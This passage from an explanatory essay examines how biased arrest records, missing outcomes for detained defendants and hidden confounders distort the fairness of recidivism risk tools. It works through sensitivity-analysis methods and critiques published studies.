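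There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Pollanen finds that Black defendants in the COMPAS data have 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. The theorem predicts such a pattern, but any difference in the number of risk factors could produce it, whether the difference came from policing or behavior. Pollanen presents the comparison as an illustration, not as proof that surveillance is the cause. These figures also can't test whether the groups are equally violent, because the outcome is an arrest for violence.

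### Whether arrests for serious violence are a better label

Defenders of risk tools can accept much of this and still argue that it applies mainly to minor offenses. Police choose where to look for drugs, but they usually learn about a robbery or a stabbing because someone reports it, and they have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* similarly notes that the share of racial disparity due to offending rather than officials' decisions varies between violent and drug crimes.

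National figures give this reply some support. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that Black people were 13% of the US population in 2018, but 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes and 36% of those arrested for serious nonfatal violent crimes. Earlier studies that Fogliato and colleagues review found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report about offenders. But Mayson points out that police have arrested Black people for marijuana much more often than white people, although the two groups use it at about the same rate.

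Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much this matters for four tools in use. They calculated the tools' scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and white people of similar age, the same sex and similar arrest records. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offenses each group commits per arrest, assigned the missing offenses to individuals partly at random, and matched people on the resulting totals. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, as a percentage of each tool's range:

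| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gap is smaller for the violent-arrest score than for the any-arrest score from the same system. The researchers think this is probably because of drug and drunk-driving offenses, for which the surveys show that police arrest Black men at higher rates than white men. This explanation fits the reply, but even the violent-arrest score has a gap of nearly 5 points, because a tool that predicts violence can still draw on a distorted record.

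The survey estimates largely determine the direction of these results, so the study's contribution is its estimate of the size of the gaps, which is uncertain. The arrest rates are national, but everyone in the study is from one county, and Fogliato and colleagues show how much such rates vary between places. Matching on estimated offenses didn't consistently widen the gaps for Hispanic people, but those results depended heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

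The reply is therefore strongest as a claim about national averages by race. It doesn't show that arrests track violent offending equally well in Memphis and Nashville, and a tool scores people in particular places. If police arrest Black men more readily for minor offenses, PATTERN's general tool overstates their risk of *offending*, relative to white men, by more than the 6.6 points measured against arrests and returns to custody. PATTERN's violence tool underpredicts Black men's arrests, and the direction of any correction depends on where the men live and which violent crimes are involved.

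Switching to violence makes prediction harder, because violence is rare. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it couldn't predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. In such cases, Mayson advises making no prediction rather than predicting "any arrest" just because the data are plentiful. I think she is right about detention, where a mistaken score can take away someone's freedom, but a distorted score may still be useful for deciding whom to offer help.

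Better data could narrow the disagreement. The FBI reports don't identify offenders, so they can't be used to link one person's offenses over time. Researchers can make that link with surveys that follow people and record their own accounts of their offending. Fogliato and colleagues mention one such survey, of young offenders in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Comparing its participants' accounts with their arrests would give a direct estimate of the second factor in the formula. The estimate would cover only young offenders in those two places, and its accuracy would depend on how truthfully they answered.

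## Whether released defendants can stand in for detained ones

Uneven policing distorts the records of people who are free to offend, but people in jail have no comparable record. A developer who wants a risk estimate for every defendant must therefore make an assumption about those in jail. Developers usually use the missing-outcome form of the no-unmeasured-confounders assumption, under which detained defendants would, if released, reoffend at the same rate as released defendants with the same recorded features.

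The problem mainly affects bail. PATTERN's reviewers, for example, studied people who had all left prison.

### What 600 released defendants reveal about 1,000

Suppose that a court handles 1,000 defendants of the same race, all charged with the same type of crime. Judges release 600 of them, and the police rearrest 180 of those, or 30%. The other 400 stay in jail. The rearrest rate for all 1,000, if judges had released everyone, depends on what we assume about the 400:

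| Assumption about the detained | Their rate if released | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the released | 30% | 30% |
| Odds within a factor of two of the released | 17.6% to 46.2% | 25.1% to 36.5% |
| None | 0% to 100% | 18% to 58% |

The last row comes from counting alone. If none of the 400 would have had a new arrest, the total is 180, and if all would have, it is 580.

For the middle row, a rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Halving the odds gives 3 to 14, a rate of 3/17, and doubling them gives 6 to 7, a rate of 6/13. If p is the rate among released people and Γ is the largest factor by which the odds can differ, the rate among detained people lies between

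p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses this formula to determine which conclusions about a model still hold when some outcomes are missing. Setting Γ to 1 gives the missing-outcome form.

More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges much. With a million defendants and the same proportions, the range without any assumption would still be 40 points wide, because judges detained 40% of them. Knowing how judges decide does narrow it. For example, someone who is confident that judges detain riskier people can treat 30% as the minimum.

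### What judges know that the file omits

The missing-outcome form allows judges to use information that isn't in the file, as long as it doesn't help predict rearrest among people with the same recorded features. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) gives a defendant's demeanor as an example of an unmeasured confounder. People who seem responsible may be more likely to be released and also more likely to return to court. Family support could be another confounder, since a judge may be more willing to release someone whose relatives have come to the hearing, and those relatives may also help keep that person out of trouble.

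Judges who detain people for reasons unrelated to risk therefore produce better data than judges who are good at spotting risk.

The ability to pay bail can affect who stays in jail even if the judge knows nothing about it. Two defendants may have the same file and the same bail, but only one can pay. If poverty raises the risk of rearrest, the people who remain in jail are riskier than those who paid.

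*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* lists release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, and money bail as alternatives to detention. The rearrest rate of supervised defendants may not show what detained people would have done if released without supervision.

### How release rates create or hide a racial gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, 500 with family support and 500 without. The risk of rearrest is 20% with support and 40% without, so it averages 30% in both groups. The file doesn't record family support, but judges can see it. They release everyone who has it, along with 100 of the others in A and 400 of the others in B.

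| | Released | Rearrested | Rate among released | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 140 | 23.3% | 30% |
| B | 900 | 260 | 28.9% | 30% |

Group A looks nearly 6 points safer than group B only because judges were stricter with its members. A model trained on these records would give A lower risk scores.

Different release rates can also hide a real gap in rearrest rates. Suppose instead that the police rearrest 30% of the released members of both groups, and judges again release 600 members of A and 900 of B. If the detained members of both groups would have had twice the odds of rearrest, the true rates are 36.5% for A and 31.6% for B. If we assume nothing about detained people, A's rate could be anywhere from 19 percentage points below B's to 31 points above it.

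Jung and colleagues describe a similar reversal with age. In their example, judges require bail from young men, the riskiest defendants, and release everyone else. The released young people are therefore all women, and 5% of them miss court, compared with 10% of older defendants. A model that uses only age will predict that young people are safer, although they are riskier on average.

They argue that such reversals may not be a serious problem in practice. If a model understates everyone's risk by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, and a court that detains the riskiest tenth will detain the same people. But this is less reassuring for comparisons between races. In the family support example, the model understates A's risk by more than a fifth and B's by only 4%.

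### A bail study that allows for hidden information

In *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020) estimated how much hidden information could matter in real bail decisions. They used about 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American city between 2010 and 2015, each with 64 features covering the charges and the defendant. The outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk that judges there could consider.

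Judges released 69% of these defendants without bail, and 15% of those missed a court date. They set bail for the other 31%, of whom 9% missed a court date. Some of the defendants with bail were in jail and others had money at stake, so their lower rate doesn't show that judges set bail for the safer defendants.

The researchers wanted to know what would happen if courts released everybody whose predicted risk was below some cutoff. When such a rule agrees with what the judge did, the outcome is in the data. When it disagrees, the outcome has to be estimated. They did this in three steps:

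1. They used the recorded features to estimate each defendant's chance of missing court if released, the chance of missing court with bail, and the chance that the judge would set bail.
2. They gave each defendant an unknown number, u, to represent what the judge knew but the file omits. A higher u makes bail more likely, and it also makes missing court more likely, with or without bail.
3. They sorted a test sample of 10,000 cases into ten groups by predicted risk and let the influence of u vary between groups. A computer then worked out which values were plausible given the data, and so how many people might miss court under each rule.

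The usual estimate, which assumes no hidden factor, was below the resulting 95% range for rules that release almost everyone and above it for rules that require bail from almost everyone. The ranges were wider for rules that differed more from what judges had done. Even so, some rules would have both released more people and reduced the share who missed court.

The model's assumptions largely determine the direction of the first two results. Because u can only push bail and missed court dates in the same direction, the model rules out judges who tend to set bail for people who are safer than their files suggest. The researchers say this restriction isn't strictly necessary but makes the calculation easier.

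In tests on artificial data where every outcome was known, the method's ranges contained the true value even when most of the features were hidden, in one case everything except age. The ranges were wider when more was hidden. An older method, which allows a hidden factor to double or triple the odds of bail and of missing court, often missed the true value on the same data. A factor of two, as in the example with 1,000 defendants, is therefore not necessarily cautious, although judges may know less beyond the file than was hidden in these tests.

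The new method avoids choosing such a factor, but it still makes an assumption about hidden information through the form of the model and the number of groups. The researchers acknowledge that their ranges will be poor if the model is unreasonable. Their tests treated recorded facts, such as earlier missed court dates, as if they were hidden, and a judge's impression of a defendant may behave differently. The study doesn't report results by race or for rearrest, so it can't show how far hidden information distorts racial gaps in recidivism.

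### False positive rates under release

A false positive rate is meant to measure how often a tool labels people high risk when they would not reoffend. Records can't show which detained people would not have reoffended if released.

Take the first 1,000 defendants again, and suppose that a tool uses their prior arrests to label 500 of them high risk. Judges release 450 of the people labelled low risk, and the police rearrest 90 of them, or 20%. They release only 150 of the people labelled high risk, and the police rearrest 90 of them, or 60%. The totals are the same as before, but an analyst could now report three different false positive rates:

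| People counted as not reoffending | Labelled high risk | All | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, with no new arrest | 60 | 420 | 14% |
| Everyone with no new arrest, including the detained | 410 | 820 | 50% |
| Everyone who would have no new arrest if released | 200 | 600 | 33% |

The first rate leaves out most people with a high-risk label, because judges detained them. The second counts every detained person as someone who would not reoffend, so all 350 with a high-risk label count as mistakes. The third is the one we want, but it depends on the missing-outcome form of the assumption, with the label as one of the recorded features.

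Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, define fairness in terms of this third rate. In the present notation, with Y(1) for the outcome under release, it is

P(high risk | Y(1) = 0, Z = z).

One definition of fairness requires a tool's false positive and false negative rates to be the same for every race. These rates are based on what would happen if a judge made a different decision, not if the defendant were of a different race, so the definition avoids the dispute over whether race can be a cause.

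An example of a school that assigns tutors to students who might fail shows why recorded outcomes can mislead. Of the students who would fail without a tutor, 60% in the minority group already have one, compared with 40% in the majority group. When judged by who actually fails, a tool has the same error rates in both groups and catches 80% of the students who fail. But it tends to miss students who passed only because they had a tutor. As tutoring becomes more effective, the tool misses more of the students who need a tutor, especially in the minority group.

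Detention is the extreme case because it prevents rearrest entirely. With the same numbers but judges instead of tutors, the tool would identify only 38% of the people in the minority group who would reoffend if released, and 52% of those in the majority group.

To estimate the rates under release, Mishler and colleagues count each person as a fraction of someone who would not reoffend. The fraction is one minus the rearrest rate among released people with the same race, features and label. In the example, each person labelled high risk counts as 0.4 and each person labelled low risk as 0.8, which gives 200 and 400. This requires some chance of release for every kind of defendant, and it requires

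Y(1) ⊥ D | X, Z, S,

where D is the judge's decision and S is the tool's label. Among people with the same race, features and label, release must be unrelated to what they would do if free.

They consider this plausible if the tool largely determines the decision, or if it predicts the outcome accurately. Neither condition fits American courts very well. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Utah trial in which judges who saw a score's recommendation for release without bail still required cash bail about 72% of the time. The tools are also far from accurate enough to leave judges with nothing to add.

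If we assume nothing about detained people, the false positive rate in the example could be anywhere from 13% to 53%. If their odds of rearrest are within a factor of two of the odds for released people with the same label, the false positive rate is between 27% and 40%.

The label also changes the estimate of overall risk. If the missing-outcome form holds once we know the label, 55% of the detained people would have been arrested again if released. Their odds of a new arrest are nearly three times those of released people, and the rate for all 1,000 people is 40%. An analyst who knew only race and crime type, and allowed the odds to differ by a factor of two, would have estimated at most 36.5%. Recording prior arrests corrects this error, but it would not correct an error caused by information only the judge had.

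Mishler and colleagues also propose a way to make an existing tool meet their definition. A computer changes some of the tool's labels at random, with probabilities that depend only on the label and the person's race. It chooses the probabilities that minimize errors while keeping the racial gaps within set limits. In one simulation, eliminating gaps of 23 and 40 points in the two error rates raised the overall error from 24% to 34%. The method has to use each defendant's race when assigning a label, which American developers usually avoid for legal reasons.

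### Training and testing against a hidden factor

Two methods from 2026 assume that hidden information has limited influence, but neither used criminal justice data.

Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, train the risk score itself to withstand a hidden factor. Applied to bail, their method would start from released defendants and give more weight to those whose features made release unlikely. Someone with a 25% chance of release would count as four people. But the true chance may depend on things only the judge knew. The method therefore lets the odds of release differ from the estimate by up to a factor of Γ, and chooses the score that performs best under the most damaging weights that this range allows. This resembles the δ version of Duchi and colleagues' training method, but here the hidden factor affects whose outcomes appear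 in the data.

The method also restricts the weights in two ways. The weighted group must have roughly the same mix of recorded features as the whole population, and the decision-makers' extra information must, on average, have helped them identify people at higher risk.

The researchers tested the method on 15 public datasets, on subjects such as wine quality and spam. They simulated past decisions that depended on the outcome, then hid the outcome for every case that had received the intervention. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, was up to 28.9% lower than with a standard doubly robust method and up to 9.8% lower than with an earlier robust method.

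The method reduced error the most in the most extreme test, from 0.235 to 0.167. In that test, two people with the same features but different outcomes could differ by a factor of about 55 in their odds of receiving the intervention. With no hidden factor, the method did slightly worse than the standard one even at its mildest setting, with an error of 0.074 against 0.066.

The method also did worse when past decision-makers chose badly. When the researchers reversed the decisions, so that the intervention tended to go to lower-risk people, its error was 0.149, compared with 0.119 for the standard method. Dropping the restriction about decision-makers reduced its error to 0.111. A developer who used this method for bail would therefore need some idea of whether judges' private information improves their decisions.

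Mansouri examines how bad a model's worst errors could be, without changing the model. The measure is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, and the method gives the exact range of values that fit the data for a given Γ. In a simulation with Γ set to 2, the width of the range, including sampling error, fell from 0.61 to 0.15 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000. About 0.09 of that width came from the missing outcomes and would remain however large the sample.

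Mansouri then hid more than half of the known outcomes in a set of loans and tried to rank three models by their worst errors. Assuming the loans with hidden outcomes were like the others produced a ranking in all 120 comparisons, but 16 were wrong. Allowing for the true strength of the selection, a factor of three, left some comparisons undecided. For the worst 5% of losses, this second method ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and none incorrectly.

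The method can also identify which missing outcomes would be most useful to recover. In the loan data, recovering the roughly 16% it identified removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about one model's worst losses, compared with 16% for a random selection. A hospital could recover some missing outcomes by looking up patients who went elsewhere for care. A court can't look up whether a detained person would have had a new arrest, because that person was not released.

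### Utah judges who never saw the defendant

Imai and colleagues analyzed 9,855 first arrests from a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties. The assessment combines age and criminal history into scores and a recommendation about release. Judges saw it only in randomly selected cases.

Judges in these counties make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing, so a defendant's demeanor can't affect it. The researchers obtained the materials the judges saw, including the arresting officer's written account of the arrest. They used a language model to turn these accounts into numbers they could adjust for. They consider the missing-outcome form of the assumption plausible here because they had everything the judge had.

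This is a much better basis for the assumption than most court data provide, although the adjustment still has to capture whatever in the officer's account influenced the judge. The researchers study the judge's decision to require cash bail, not detention itself. A defendant's ability to pay matters only after that decision, so it biases the comparison only if it also influenced the judge. But because some defendants pay, the results describe the effect of requiring bail rather than the effect of detention.

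The raw figures show why the details of the file matter. These are the shares of defendants with a new arrest or citation for an offense that can lead to jail, within two years, among cases where the judge didn't see the assessment:

| Assessment's recommendation | Judge released without bail | Judge required cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Release without bail | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Something stricter | 17.4% | 23.1% |

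Even among people with the same recommendation, those who had to post bail were more likely to be arrested again, although some of them spent part of the two years in jail. Judges may have seen signs of risk in the file that the recommendation doesn't reflect, or bail itself may have increased the risk. If the first explanation is right, an analyst who had only the recommendation would underestimate the risk of those who had to post bail.

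The researchers want courts to consider what would happen under each possible decision, not only under release. They distinguish four kinds of defendant:

| | No new arrest with cash bail | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest if released | Safe | Backlash |
| New arrest if released | Preventable | Hopeless |

An ordinary risk score treats "preventable" and "hopeless" defendants alike because both would be arrested again if released, but bail prevents a new arrest only for the preventable ones. A "triage score" would estimate the chance that a defendant is of each kind. Nobody can observe the same person's outcomes both with and without bail, so the researchers restrict how a court may value combinations of those outcomes. They can then estimate a policy's average value without knowing which kind each defendant is. The paper doesn't build a score that a court could use.

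The trial randomized whether judges saw the assessment, not whether defendants were released, so most of the analysis still needs the missing-outcome form of the assumption. But when the only choice is between release and cash bail, the trial can show without that assumption whether judges do better with the assessment, because randomization made the two sets of cases comparable. The answer depends on how a court weighs the harms involved. Judges who saw the assessment were more lenient, so the assessment looks better the more harmful the court considers cash bail.

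Differences between judges can also provide evidence about people whom some judges would detain. Imai and colleagues mention studies that use the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that a strict judge handles the first 1,000 defendants and a more lenient judge handles another 1,000, who are similar because cases are assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 800 people, and the police rearrest 272 of them. If the 800 include everyone like the 600 whom the strict judge releases, then 92 of the extra 200 are rearrested, a rate of 46%. The missing-outcome form of the assumption would have implied 30%. Even with no assumption about the people still in jail, the rate for all 1,000 must now lie between 27% and 47%, instead of between 18% and 58%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 people whom even the lenient judge detains.

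## How strong a hidden factor must be to overturn a fairness claim

An analyst can calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change a conclusion. The ranges for detained defendants came from this kind of calculation. The same reasoning, which goes back to a dispute about cigarettes, applies to the claim that race affects a score or a rearrest rate.

In the 1950s, several studies found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that such a gene might exist, but to explain the association it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and they considered that implausible. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, add that researchers later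 found a genetic variant that affects both smoking and lung cancer. At a given level of smoking, it multiplies the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7, far too little to explain the association.

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers therefore assume a hidden factor of a certain strength, recalculate the result and judge whether a factor that strong is plausible. That judgment can be badly wrong. In 1976, Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who didn't. Those who took it lived about 160 days longer on average. To explain even the low end of the margin of error, a hidden factor would have had to add 100 days, which seems like a lot. But the researchers hadn't adjusted for the stage of the disease, and later randomized trials found no effect. The public COMPAS file has a similar weakness, since it omits the answers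 about schooling and work that go into the score.

### The bias factor

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, turned Cornfield's argument into a formula that works for any kind of hidden factor. Let F be the number of times as common the factor is in one group as in the other, and let R be the number of times by which it multiplies the risk. If group membership has no effect of its own, the risk ratio between the groups can be at most

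(F × R) / (F + R − 1).

This is the bias factor. If the hidden factor has more than two levels, F is the largest ratio at any level, and R compares the riskiest level with the safest.

In the running example, high-unemployment areas are home to 70% of A and 20% of B, so F is 3.5. Living there doubles the risk of rearrest, so R is 2. The bias factor is 7/4.5, or 1.56. The actual risk ratio is 51% divided by 36%, or 1.42, so the area is strong enough to account for the whole gap. (The ratio would reach 1.56 if all of A and two sevenths of B lived in such areas.)

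An analyst who had never heard of the job market could work backwards from 1.42:

| Times as common in A | Smallest increase in risk that could produce a ratio of 1.42 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3.5 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times |

Cornfield's original argument requires both F and R to be at least 1.42. Ding and VanderWeele's formula also requires at least one of them to be 2.2 or more.

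The title of their paper refers to an analysis without assumptions, but they explain that this applies only to statements about how strong a factor must be. Researchers must still judge whether such a factor exists. The formula also can't distinguish a common cause from a mediator, so a gap that the area accounts for may still be an effect of race.

### Rosenbaum's Γ and the COMPAS estimates

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method for matched data. If matching works perfectly, two people with the same recorded characteristics have the same odds of receiving the treatment. Γ is the largest factor by which a hidden difference could make their odds differ. The analyst raises Γ from 1 until the result is no longer statistically significant.

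Suppose we match 1,000 members of A with 1,000 members of B in the running example, all with property charges. On average, the police rearrest only the member of A in 326 pairs and only the member of B in 176. We can ignore the other pairs, since their two members have the same outcome. If race had no effect and Γ were 1, the person rearrested in each of these 502 pairs would be equally likely to be from A or B. If race had no effect but Γ were larger, the member of A could be the one rearrested in up to Γ/(1 + Γ) of them. When Γ is 2, this is two thirds, or 335 pairs, so 326 would be unremarkable. The result stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.6. Collecting more pairs would raise this only as far as 326/176, or 1.85, because a result with a yes-or-no outcome can't stay significant at a Γ above the ratio of these two counts.

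That makes the robustness claims in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* very hard to believe. Khademi and Honavar report that their four estimates of the effect of race on COMPAS predictions withstand values of Γ between 5.5 and 9:

| Matching method | Odds ratio | Claimed Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 2.08 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbor with caliper | 1.29 | 7.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance with caliper | 1.39 | 8 |
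| Full matching | 1.87 | 5.5 |

The result would withstand a Γ of 9 only if the Black defendant had the high-risk prediction in more than 90% of the pairs whose predictions differ. With an odds ratio of 2.08, the share is probably about two thirds. The odds ratios come from a regression run after matching, so they may not exactly equal the ratio of the pair counts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

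The two estimates with calipers were not significant to begin with. SAS's *The PSMATCH Procedure* describes the method as a search for the tipping point of a significant result. Allowing for hidden bias can only raise the worst-case p-value, so an estimate with a starting p-value of 0.25 has no tipping point to find. Khademi and Honavar report the four values of Γ without the p-values behind them, so it isn't clear how they arrived at those values.

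Results from other fields also suggest that something went wrong. According to a teaching page from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the link between smoking and lung cancer withstands a Γ of 5. More typical results fail at much lower values. In *Evaluating the Effect of Appropriate Complementary Feeding Practices on Child Growth*, a study of children in Malawi, the three findings fail at values between 1.1 and 1.8.

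Even a correct Γ would be hard to interpret here, because the "treatment" is being Black. In a drug study, Γ describes how doctors choose patients, and we can ask whether they favor healthier ones. Nobody assigns race, so Γ can only describe how well hidden characteristics predict the race of people with the same file. In a segregated county, they may predict it very well, so a Γ that would be very large in medicine may be ordinary for race. In the running example, the odds of belonging to A are 70 to 20 in high-unemployment areas and 30 to 80 elsewhere. They differ by a factor of 9.3, which is more than any value that Khademi and Honavar claim their result withstands.

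This comparison is a little unfair, because Γ allows for a hidden factor that almost completely determines the outcome, and area doesn't. The manual for Rosenbaum's software on R-universe gives a conversion. If a hidden factor multiplies the odds of treatment by λ and the odds that a pair differs in the expected direction by δ, it is equivalent to

Γ = (λδ + 1) / (λ + δ).

Living in a high-unemployment area multiplies the odds of rearrest by 3.5. If we use this for δ, the area's Γ falls from 9.3 to about 2.6, which is still more than enough to overturn a ratio of 1.85.

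Γ has a clearer meaning when the treatment is an official's perception of someone's race. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, define the treatment this way in a study of police encounters in New York City, so we can ask what else differs between the encounters. COMPAS has no such official, because a formula calculates the score.

*Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) provides a more defensible check on the COMPAS estimates by extending Cornfield's conditions to odds ratios. A hidden factor would need an odds ratio of at least 1.87 with both race and the prediction to account for the full-matching estimate, and at least 1.21 with both to account for the low end of that estimate's 95% interval. Answers about schooling and work could plausibly have associations that strong, since they enter the score directly.

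### Counterfactual fairness and correlated errors

Some developers try to build fairness into a model by asking what it would have predicted for the same person if they had belonged to another group. In the present notation, a score is counterfactually fair if

P(S(z′) = s | X = x, Z = z) = P(S(z) = s | X = x, Z = z)

for every score s and every other group z′. This is stricter than changing the race on the form, because a person of another race might also have had fewer prior arrests or a different job.

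To calculate S(z′), the developer needs a causal model in which each feature is the sum of two parts. One part is predicted from race and earlier features, and the other is an error term that stands for whatever is particular to the person. The developer estimates each person's error terms, changes the person's race in the model, and recalculates the features and the score. A model that uses only the error terms should be counterfactually fair, because changing a person's race doesn't change their error terms.

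That works if the causal model is right, which usually includes the assumption that the error terms are independent. Suppose a developer believes that race affects prior arrests, and that prior arrests reduce the number of months a person works. Each arrest actually reduces work by one month. But drug problems both increase arrests and reduce work, so the developer's regression estimates a reduction of two months per arrest.

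Suppose a Black defendant has five prior arrests and ten months of work, but would have had three arrests and twelve months of work if he had been white. The developer calculates his error term for work, ignoring a constant, by adding back two months per arrest. This gives 10 + 10 = 20 for the real defendant and 12 + 6 = 18 for his white counterpart. The two should be equal because they describe the same person, so a score based on this error term is not counterfactually fair. With the correct figure of one month per arrest, both would be 15.

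Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, worked out how to measure the damage:

1. Fit the guessed model, which has independent errors, and train a predictor that uses only those errors.
2. Fit a second model with the same causal arrows, but let the errors be correlated up to some limit between 0 and 1.
3. Use the second model to calculate what each person's features would have been in another group.
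4. Give the predictor both the real and the counterfactual features. The average squared difference between its predictions is the counterfactual unfairness.

With two features, the worst case is a correlation at the limit. With three or more, a computer has to search for the worst combination, because some combinations are impossible. For example, one feature can't have a correlation of 0.8 with each of two uncorrelated features.

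The researchers tried this on two datasets, both with race as the protected attribute. In the first, the model predicts American law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. In the second, the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service, it predicts health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization. In both, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then changed little until the correlation was close to 1. They suspect that the early rise comes from a small error in the model and that the late rise for the law students comes from numerical instability.

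At every correlation they tried, the counterfactually fair model was less unfair than two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without. But they measured an ordinary model's unfairness by how much its predictions differed from the counterfactually fair model's. An ordinary model that predicts better for reasons unrelated to race would also score as more unfair, so the comparison favors their method.

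The models' structure may also have kept the unfairness low. In both datasets, the causal model lets race affect every feature directly. If the developer in the arrest example had done the same, the regression would have estimated two extra months of work for Black defendants, and the error term would have been 18 in both cases. Correlated errors cause no unfairness in a purely linear model of this kind, so any unfairness must come from curved relationships or from how the model is fitted. If a developer wrongly leaves out some of race's direct effects, the model could be much more unfair than these results suggest.

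The method also considers only hidden factors that link one feature with another, whereas the main worry in recidivism prediction is hidden factors linked with race. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, also allow for those, and give housing, family background and birthplace as examples. For a hidden factor of a given strength, they calculate the range in which the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race could lie. They then train a model to keep even the worst-case values small.

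In one set of artificial data with a strong hidden factor, the direct effect was between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary model, 0.05 to 0.06 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden factor, and 0.00 to 0.01 for the paper's own model. For drug offenders in a US survey of prison inmates, the ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the paper's model predicted similar lengths for everyone. The survey results show that the method changes the predictions as intended, but they can't confirm that the ranges contain the true effects of race, because nobody knows those effects.

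### Sensitivity curves in fairness audits

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose making such calculations part of official audits. An institution would publish a causal graph in advance and mark which paths from the protected attribute to the decision are acceptable. The auditor would then calculate the share of people whose decision would change if the attribute acted only through the unacceptable paths. The audit would report a curve showing how this share changes as a hypothetical hidden factor gets stronger, rather than a single figure.

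They tested the idea on lending, with gender or sex as the protected attribute. Their main dataset had 10,000 synthetic credit applicants, designed to match summary figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. In a version of this dataset with direct discrimination against women, the share was 43%. With the strongest hidden factor they tried, the low end of the margin of error was still about 21%, well above their limit of 5%. In the German Credit dataset of 1,000 people, which they also used, the share was 20%, and the low end of the margin of error never fell below 17%.

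Publishing the graph first is a good idea, because it stops an institution from choosing whichever graph makes its model look fair. But both curves are for models that fail the audit. For a court, it would be at least as important to know whether a hidden factor could make an unfair model pass. The experiments also suggest that a wrong graph can matter more than a hidden factor. When Kareem and Çeliktaş removed the arrow for direct discrimination from the graph, the measured share fell from 43% to about 1%, and the audit missed the discrimination.

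Biases in the data can also undermine an audit that makes no causal claims. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) tested common fairness measures with three kinds of model on 14 datasets and found that even minor biases could undermine the results. A recidivism audit would therefore need one sensitivity curve for errors in the arrest label and another for hidden common causes.

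### Using measured factors as benchmarks

An auditor using any of these methods still has to judge how strong a hidden factor could plausibly be. Researchers often use the factors they did measure as a guide, a practice known as benchmarking. Zhang and Small illustrate it with a study in which girls who lost a sibling got about 0.52 fewer years of education. The study didn't record whether the sibling had been disabled, but it did record whether the mother had given birth as a teenager, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If a sibling's disability matters no more than that, it can't fully explain the result. But once we allow for sampling error, teenage motherhood might account for as much as 0.38 years and the sibling's death for as little as 0.34, so the comparison is inconclusive.

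*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) applies benchmarking to race. It examines whether prosecutors in a large US county treated Black and white people differently in charging decisions, apparently using the same felony arrests that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyzed. After adjustment, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found that a hidden factor as strong as the recorded police district or alleged offense could have changed the sign of the estimate, but one as strong as criminal history or the use of a weapon couldn't have.

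Even a weak hidden factor could change the sign of an estimate so close to zero, so this is a weak test. It is more useful to ask how much discrimination a hidden factor could conceal. If the factor were as strong as everything in the file except the alleged offense, the true effect could be more than 13 points. The researchers consider that scenario extreme and conclude that race had a limited effect on charging. Their conclusion is reasonable if the file contains most of what the prosecutors saw, but they acknowledge that some of that information is missing, such as forensic evidence.

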